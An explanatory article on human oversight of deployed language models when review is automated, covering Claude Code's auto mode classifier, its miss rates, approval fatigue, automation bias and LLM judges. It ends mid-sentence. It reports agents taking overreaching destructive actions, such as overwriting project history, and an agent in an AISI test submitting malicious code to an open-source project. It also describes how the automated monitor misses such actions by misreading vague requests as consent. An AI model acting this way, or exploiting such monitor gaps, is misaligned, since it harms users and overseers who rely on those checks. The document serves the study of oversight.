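# Human oversight of deployed language models when routine evaluation is automated

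## What does it mean to remove humans from routine evaluation, and when is the remaining oversight meaningful?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor it in use, with the power to intervene, in order to reduce harm. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people supervise automatic machinery in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. One lasting finding is that people are poor at keeping watch for long periods when nothing goes wrong.

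A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Companies build these models into assistants, which answer questions, and agents, which also take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A busy assistant produces more answers in a day than its operator's staff could read, so operators now leave much of the checking to other software, often a second language model. Some people remain involved, but what they can do about an error depends on which part of the checking they have given up.

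### Output review and system evaluation

"Routine evaluation" can mean output review or system evaluation. Output review checks single answers or actions, before or after they take effect. System evaluation measures how a model behaves over many test questions or sampled conversations. An organisation can automate one and keep people involved in the other.

Suppose a national benefits agency runs an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a day. (The agency and all its figures are invented.) Claimants ask whether they qualify for housing support, what counts as income and which form to send. Reading one conversation and checking it against the rules takes about three minutes. Reviewing every conversation would therefore take 5,000 hours a day, which is the work of 625 people on eight-hour shifts, without allowing for illness or holidays.

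When the agency launches its language model and has few users, a caseworker approves every answer before the claimant sees it. As traffic grows, the agency installs an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an output in place of a human approver. People no longer take part in output review, but the agency's quality team still reads a few hundred conversations each week and marks the mistakes. If the agency replaces this team with an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of another model or its own, people no longer take part in system evaluation either, and managers see the judge's scores as a percentage on a dashboard.

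The two steps carry different risks, because a wrong answer that an automated reviewer lets through harms one claimant, while a mistaken judge can let a fault continue for weeks across thousands of conversations. If parliament raises an income limit, for example, and both the assistant and the judge still use the old figure, the judge will score the wrong answers as correct and the dashboard will show no problem.

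Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a real case of each. By default, its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default from August 14, 2026 for new sessions on several subscription plans. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) now checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an October update, Anthropic extended the change to most Claude apps. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

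Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use agents, is an example of system evaluation. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps in which a model operates other software, and Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy. Staff compared the ratings with internal data where they could, but privacy constraints kept them from reading the underlying customer records. Based on the ratings, the company estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way. This estimate of how much people supervise models therefore depends on a model's classifications, which people could only partly check.

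### In the loop and on the loop

In output review, a person *in the loop* approves each case before it takes effect, while a person *on the loop* watches the process and can step in. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew this distinction at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, reported in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*. She added that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples, and may run continuously or start only when an affected person requests it. In the benefits agency, the caseworker who releases each answer is in the loop, and a supervisor who follows live conversations on a screen and can take one over is on the loop. The seminar's participants imagined supervising AI psychotherapy this way, from a control room.

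As users of Claude Code gain experience, they appear to shift from approving each action to intervening when needed. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rise from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop approving every step and step in when something needs redirection. On this view, good oversight requires that people be able to intervene when it matters, but not that they approve every action.

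That reading is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence for it because many had nothing to do with catching an error. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or a correction, 17% were users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% were users who already had enough help to go on alone. The study also has no count of the harmful actions that nobody interrupted, which would be needed to test the reading. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones.

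Having a human approve actions does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Anthropic reported, when it changed the default, that Claude Code users had approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action. The company suspects that many of them clicked by reflex, though careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless. The suspicion is more credible because users rejected 39% of plans when Claude presented a whole plan for approval. The same users seem to exercise judgement when decisions are large and infrequent, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

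### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Approval and live monitoring both concern single outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, defines human oversight more broadly, as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. For oversight to be deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure, so an employee who happens to notice a mistake does not count.

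The authors divide this activity into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** works on single outputs, which a person can stop, change or override before harm occurs. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the benefits agency it is the caseworker or the supervisor at the screen.
- **Systemic oversight** works on patterns across many cases. A system designer may notice that a model's performance is drifting and retrain it. At the agency, a quality team might find that answers about self-employed claimants are often wrong, and then rewrite the assistant's instructions or withdraw it from the subject.
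- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulatory and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer may use patient reports to order a model's retraining, and the agency's legal officer could suspend the assistant for breaking benefits law.

Automating the caseworker's job therefore need not remove people from the other two layers, but it does change the information they receive. In the framework, people in the real-time layer can alert the systemic layer to risks they lack the power to address. Once caseworkers stop reading conversations, those alerts stop, and the quality team has to rely on logs, complaints and automated scores. Complaints are a poor substitute in this setting because a claimant who is wrongly told she does not qualify may believe it and never apply.

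More layers of oversight can also lead each person to count on somebody else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility.

Some researchers would not count the systemic layer as human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. That influence can include adjusting the system's parameters, but the paper treats monitoring the system's performance as an additional duty that an overseer may have, separate from oversight itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also emphasizes the real-time layer. Its *Human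 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that while the system is running, an operator can still step in before an output takes effect.

Under the narrow view, an agency that hands output review to a model has given up most of its human oversight, whatever its quality team does, while under the wide view it has moved its people to other oversight work. The argument from timing is sound for an isolated error, since later analysis cannot help a claimant who has already left with a wrong answer. It is weaker for a repeated error, where correcting one instruction can protect more people than a large team of caseworkers can. There is also a practical reason to take the wide view seriously. Gaube and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many models interact, and that such systems might need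 additional limits set before deployment.

### What makes the remaining oversight meaningful

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when people are actively involved and improve the quality of the system's decisions, rather than serving as a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It reserves "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm or promoting fairness. The two definitions overlap heavily, and Sterz and colleagues use the words as synonyms.

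Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if the stop button does not work, or if their workplace ignores what they do by default. The paper calls these "pseudo-options". The EDPS describes a real example from Poland's employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers between 2014 and 2019 into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

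*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it. Software can help by reducing the number of cases an overseer has to read, as with a hiring tool mentioned by Sterz and colleagues that sets aside obviously fair evaluations. A benefits system could likewise pass on only unclear cases, such as income records that contradict a claimant's declaration, and the EDPS recommends this approach. It also warns operators not to assume that the handover will happen, because systems often fail to detect cases they cannot handle. This is a serious difficulty for any agency that automates its first check, since caseworkers who see only what a filter sends them cannot know what it kept back.

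*Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so can the job itself. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's attention inevitably wanders, the oversight is ineffective even if the supervisor is sober, trained and willing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can weaken both self-control and epistemic access.

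Overseers have *fitting intentions* when they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. They can lack these intentions out of ill will, as when a racist reviewer of university admissions uses the override to do harm, but ordinary incentives can have the same effect. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. By the EDPS's account, these employees had the theoretical power to override the system and understood enough to do it. They lacked the fourth condition, fitting intentions, because of the incentives management had set.

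Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition in which moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, so an agency cannot make a caseworker responsible for the assistant's errors merely by saying so. If she has three seconds per conversation and no working override, she will take the blame for outcomes she could not have changed.

These conditions describe the overseer. They come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. A question about outcomes is easier to apply when comparing whole arrangements, from those with people at every step to those with hardly any: *if the system erred, would the arrangement make a different outcome likely?* From here on, this question is the test of meaningful oversight.

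The test starts from an error, so a good track record does not help an arrangement pass it. If the assistant is right 98 times in 100 and a caseworker approves everything unread, most claimants get correct answers, but the oversight is worthless because it catches none of the errors. The arrangement also includes software, so to find out what the people contribute, one has to imagine it without them. If an automated reviewer would have blocked the wrong answer anyway and the caseworker only confirms its verdicts, the caseworker adds nothing.

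### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Applying the test requires measuring how often the reviewer, human or automated, makes mistakes. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants an intervention. The *miss rate* is the share of real failures that the reviewer lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. Both rates are needed, since a reviewer who flags everything has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

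Suppose that 2% of the benefits assistant's conversations contain a serious error. That makes 2,000 faulty conversations a day and 98,000 acceptable ones. An automated reviewer with a 30% miss rate flags 1,400 of the faulty conversations and misses 600. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 4,900 acceptable conversations. Caseworkers then have 6,300 flagged conversations to check each day, and fewer than one in four contains a serious error. At three minutes each, this takes 315 hours, or about 40 people, compared with the 625 people needed to check every conversation.

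Whether those 40 people change anything depends on a chain of events. The error has to reach someone, that person has to recognise it, and the correction has to arrive before the claimant acts on the wrong answer. The probability that an error ends differently is the product of the three:

P(different outcome | error) = P(reaches a person) × P(recognised | reached) × P(corrected in time | recognised)

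The automated reviewer's miss rate sets the first factor at 0.7. If caseworkers recognise 80% of the errors in front of them and correct 90% of those in time, the result is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.5, so roughly 1,000 of the day's 2,000 errors would be corrected in time. Because the factors are multiplied, one low factor is enough to make the result low. If the agency logs the caseworkers' corrections but never sends them to claimants, the last factor is zero and so is the result, even though the records will show 40 people working hard.

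If the agency instead drops the flags and has its staff read 1,000 random conversations a day, the reading takes 50 hours, or between six and seven people. They see only 1% of the faulty conversations, so the arrangement fails the test as output review, however attentive they are. It may pass as system evaluation. The sample will include about 20 faulty conversations a day. If several of them contain the same outdated income limit, and the readers have the authority to get the assistant's instructions changed that afternoon, claimants will get the right figure the next morning.

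## How much do people catch when they review every output?

In the invented benefits agency, caseworkers recognised 80% of the errors that reached them, but real reviewers can do far worse. Researchers can measure this directly by placing known errors in front of people reviewing outputs and counting how many they stop. Anthropic did this with people supervising a programming agent, and compared them with the automated reviewer that has since replaced them by default in Claude Code.

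### One dangerous command per session

For a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked with an agent in a purpose-built environment and approved or rejected its permission requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands.

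The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Their miss rates were therefore about 86% and 11%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
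| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had gone to both reviewers and either could block it, they would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the 89.0% stopped without the humans, and it would have required interrupting all 1,053 people throughout their sessions.

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. They stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5% (6 of 116) of those it wrongly let through. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. An organisation that estimates its safety by multiplying two reviewers' miss rates, which assumes they fail independently, will therefore be somewhat too optimistic.

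The number of commands blocked also depends on whether one objection is enough. When it is, auto mode and the testers together stop 943 commands. If auto mode had only given advice, and a command stopped only when the tester objected as well, they would have blocked 137. This assumes that the advice would not have changed the testers' minds, which it might well have done.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't show how any one person changed during a session. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request, which could explain part of the decline.

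### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers can leave it running for longer. In the same announcement, it promoted auto mode by reporting that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Anthropic commissioned and published the study, so the design deserves a close look.

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command than someone paid to work in a disposable environment, where a destructive command may seem harmless. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes often look like sensible steps. Users with a stake in the code probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even at four times that rate they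 would miss nearly half.

The experiment measured only misses, which is a more basic gap. Judging whether auto mode is a good reviewer also requires its false alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

The company's usage data suggest that many users had already stopped reviewing. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and many had turned off some of the checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without asking them, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automated reviewer, these users' commands would often run unreviewed.

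Independent evidence supports this, though it is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or connected tools.

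Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. People who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve.

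Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful checking. A diff, like the whole plans that users often reject, gives the reviewer something concrete to disagree with. The survey cannot show how often reviewers miss problems, and its respondents, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, do not represent developers in general.

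Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use, but this is weaker evidence than the experiment. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as damage to a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

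These are shares of flagged sessions, so they reflect the relative risk across all sessions only if the systems flag manual and auto mode sessions equally often. If, to use invented rates, they flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the harm found this way would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, so its users may also have differed from those in manual mode. A model did the grading, so any errors it made also affect the comparison.

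Anthropic nevertheless considered its evidence strong enough to make auto mode the default in August. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the default on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions.

### What the automated reviewer misses

Anthropic had described auto mode more cautiously in March 2026, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. According to that article, many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, partly because users can undo such edits. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and anything that touches outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow a harmful action.

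The check has two stages. A quick filter, tuned to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect of the slower stage on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms: 10,000 ordinary actions by staff | Misses: 52 real overreaching actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
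| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 ordinary actions, the slower stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also more than doubles the miss rate on real overreaching actions. Anthropic chose this balance, and a customer with more to lose might prefer a different one.

The 17% figure comes from actions that Claude attempted in employees' sessions. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample includes only harmful actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The company warns against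 reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do it. The classifier would then treat the vague request as permission for a destructive act.

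A human reviewer should have an advantage in judging whether an action exceeds a request, because users know what they meant. The August experiment was a poor test of that advantage, since the dangerous command was unrelated to anything the tester had asked for. The six extra catches may therefore understate what an attentive user can add in such cases.

Anthropic took this into account in March, when it advised that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks but arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved each action carefully. It also advised that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August results are consistent with this advice, but they suggest that careful review is much rarer than the approval records imply.

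### Why reviewers stop noticing

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention of people who have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Psychologists know a related effect from browser warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, describes this effect as habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. A developer who has approved forty harmless requests has had practice at approving them and has seen nothing go wrong as a result.

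Asking people to check more can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and another that refers five hundred. The second guard nominally provides more oversight but produces the worse outcome because it uses up the reviewer's attention.

Figures from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough calculation of when filtering catches more dangerous actions than full review. Suppose a reviewer who sees everything catches 5% of dangerous actions, the rate after 50 requests, while one who sees only a few requests catches 17%, the rate early in a session. If a filter passes on a share *s* of the dangerous actions, the reviewer catches 0.17 × *s* of all dangerous actions, which exceeds 0.05 once *s* is above 0.05 / 0.17, or about 0.29. On these assumptions, a filter that hid seven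 in ten dangerous actions from the reviewer would do roughly as well as full review. The calculation attributes the whole decline to fatigue, which the experiment did not establish. Both arrangements would still let most dangerous actions through.

Rare errors are harder to catch even for someone whose attention never flags. Reviewers usually have warning signs rather than proof of a mistake, and these signs, such as an odd file name or a figure that looks too high, also turn up in acceptable work. Suppose a sign is nine times as common in faulty outputs as in acceptable ones. If half of all outputs are faulty, an output with that sign has a 90% chance of being faulty. The chance falls to about 16% if one in 50 outputs is faulty, and to below 1% if one in 1,000 is.

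A sensible reviewer who weighed only those odds would stop the output in the first case and let it pass in the last, although the evidence is identical. When a mistake would be very serious, the reviewer should object on weaker evidence, but this will raise many false alarms, which colleagues who want their work approved may not tolerate. As an AI system becomes more reliable, each remaining error therefore becomes easier to excuse. Anthropic's study did not isolate this effect, because every tester met exactly one dangerous command. A study that isolated it would have to vary the share of faulty cases and keep everything else the same.

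### Trusting the machine over one's own judgement

Automation bias, first described in aviation, can affect a single decision, whereas fatigue builds up over a long run of requests. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

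A common remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's output. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 physicians, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw its recommendation before judging each recording, while the others judged first and could then revise their answer.

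The researchers then edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians overrode 58% of the errors and missed 42%. Guessing between "normal" and "abnormal" would have missed 50%.

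Forming a view before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, the physicians who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial judgements had not become significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, so they were abandoning correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the physicians losing confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Many seem to have doubted themselves when they disagreed with it.

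Few of the physicians realised that the system was failing. Without prompting, 12.5% mentioned declining reliability, and 37.5% said they had noticed it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. A hospital that relies on its physicians to report a malfunction may therefore wait a long time for a report, even while they override some of the errors.

The trial was small, and 18 of the 48 physicians were in fact final-year medical students, though controlling for experience did not change the results. The participants also worked without a patient, a medical history or other test results, any of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation. A real system would rarely go from 90% correct to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, and long reliance on an accurate system may also erode the skill needed to notice it. The AI classified heart sounds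 and produced no text, so the trial cannot show whether fluent prose makes people more or less likely to defer to an AI.

### When a person improves on the machine

In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it only 81%, so human review lowered accuracy. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they would have done alone.

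*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

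The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. As an example, they cite earlier experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate on each task. People identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion.

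An organisation should therefore find out how well the model and the human reviewer each perform alone before adding a human check. If the model is better, a reviewer with the final say will probably overrule some of its correct decisions. The finding applies less directly to a reviewer who can only add a block, as in the combined total of 943 commands, because that reviewer cannot undo a correct block and can harm performance only by raising false alarms.

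The experiments varied greatly, and most of the AI systems in them were older than today's language models. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Most of the experiments also studied people using AI to complete a task, which is not quite the same as guarding against rare, serious failures. An arrangement with slightly lower average accuracy could still be worth having if it prevented the worst outcomes.

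The same evidence can be read more hopefully. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human–AI combinations tended to outperform the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.3), although the uncertainty range includes no effect. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations clearly did worse (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

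If feedback does matter, users are unlikely to learn to review well from approval prompts. A user who approves a harmful command may not learn of the damage for weeks, if at all, and one who rejects a command usually never finds out whether it would have done harm. A benefits caseworker who releases an answer and never hears from the claimant again may also never learn whether the answer was right.

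Human reviewers do sometimes catch serious problems. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, an agent submitted malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The maintainer was in a very different position from Anthropic's testers, because the code came from a stranger and accepting it would have put the maintainer's own project and its users at risk.

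One success isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts other maintainers would have accepted. AISI's *Incident Report* credits human judgement with helping to prevent the worst outcomes, but adds that the margin was narrow in several cases. In those cases, the result depended on somebody being vigilant, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

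## How far can language models judge other language models?

Claude Code's automated reviewer only has to allow or block one action. Grading whole answers for accuracy, completeness or tone is a more demanding task for an LLM judge. Most research on judges concerns system evaluation, but misjudging individual answers is a problem in output review too.

### How a judge reaches a score

Suppose the benefits agency wants a judge to grade its assistant. Staff first write a rubric, which lists what a good answer must do (state the correct income limit, name the right form, promise no outcome) and what earns each score. Software then gives the judge the rubric, the claimant's question and the assistant's answer, and may add the benefits rules and the assistant's own instructions. The judge writes a short justification and a score, and the software records the score.

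*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, it is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference answer. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and a live conversation has only one answer to grade. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgements, but the scores can shift when the organisation changes the judge model.

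Before relying on a judge model's scores, staff normally have people label a sample of the same answers and calculate how often the judge's labels match the human ones. If the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, the organisation lets it grade the rest. The judge grades only the conversations it receives, unlike an auditing agent, which devises its own tests.

### The 2023 result

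Much of the confidence in this procedure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

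These averages include many easy comparisons. Agreement between GPT-4 and people was about 70% when two models were of similar quality and rose to nearly 100% when one was far better. An agency choosing between last month's assistant and this month's is making one of the harder comparisons. The voters judged general helpfulness, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglected safety.

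### Agreement with whom, and about what?

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because some of it happens by chance. If two reviewers each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

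*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared language model judges with three communication experts. In 200 text conversations, one person shared a problem and another offered support, which both groups rated on 21 dimensions. Agreement between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on the dimension. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

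The experts agreed well on visible features, such as whether a reply contained practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29). The model's agreement with them tended to be high or low on the same dimensions. Northwestern University's headline, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), fairly summarises the median agreement, which was 0.60 for the model and 0.58 between experts. But an organisation needs the agreement figure for the specific question it wants judged. By analogy, the benefits agency might trust a model to judge whether an answer names a form, but trust it much less to judge whether the assistant grasped the claimant's situation.

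Matching the level of agreement between human experts is also easier than it sounds. Suppose that each expert's score combines a shared view with random variation of the expert's own, and that two experts' scores correlate at *r*. If a judge's scores correlate at *c* with the shared view, and its errors are unrelated to the experts' variation, they will correlate at *c* × √*r* with a single expert's scores. The judge therefore agrees with an expert better than another expert does whenever *c* is greater than √*r*, a threshold that falls as the experts' scores get noisier. Kumar and colleagues made the test easier still by comparing the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than any one expert's.

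In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts graded six models' answers to 413 business questions of the kind that European executives face. Two experts who graded the same answer gave rubric scores that correlated at only 0.29. By the formula above, a judge's scores would correlate better than that with an individual expert's if they had a correlation above 0.54 with the experts' shared view. The one judge tested, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual experts on the ranking of the answers better than the experts agreed with each other.

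The judge also put the six models in the same overall order as the experts, but it exaggerated the differences between them. On a five-point scale, it gave the best model 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04. A company that wanted only the best model would have chosen the same one from either set of scores, but one that required an average of at least 3 would have rejected the worst model on the judge's scores and accepted it on the experts'.

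Arnal and colleagues consider the judge's high agreement an artefact of these exaggerated scores. But stretching a scale does not by itself change a ranking, so random variation in the experts' scores probably explains much of the agreement.

A judge can also agree with people while measuring something other than what the organisation cares about. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave a small model called LLaMA-7B 2.74 out of 10. After the model was trained on about 3,000 well-chosen conversations, that score rose to 5.95, but its score on a test of factual knowledge rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the model a style that matched GPT-4's preferences and, approximately, people's. An agency whose labellers reward clear and courteous answers could validate a judge that does the same, even though both the labellers and the judge would miss an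 outdated income limit in an answer.

### When failures are rare

Agreement is least informative when nearly all the answers are good, as they usually are in a system fit for release. Suppose the benefits agency has improved its assistant until only 1% of its 100,000 daily answers are bad. A "judge" that passes everything would agree with the truth 99% of the time. A judge that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones agrees less often:

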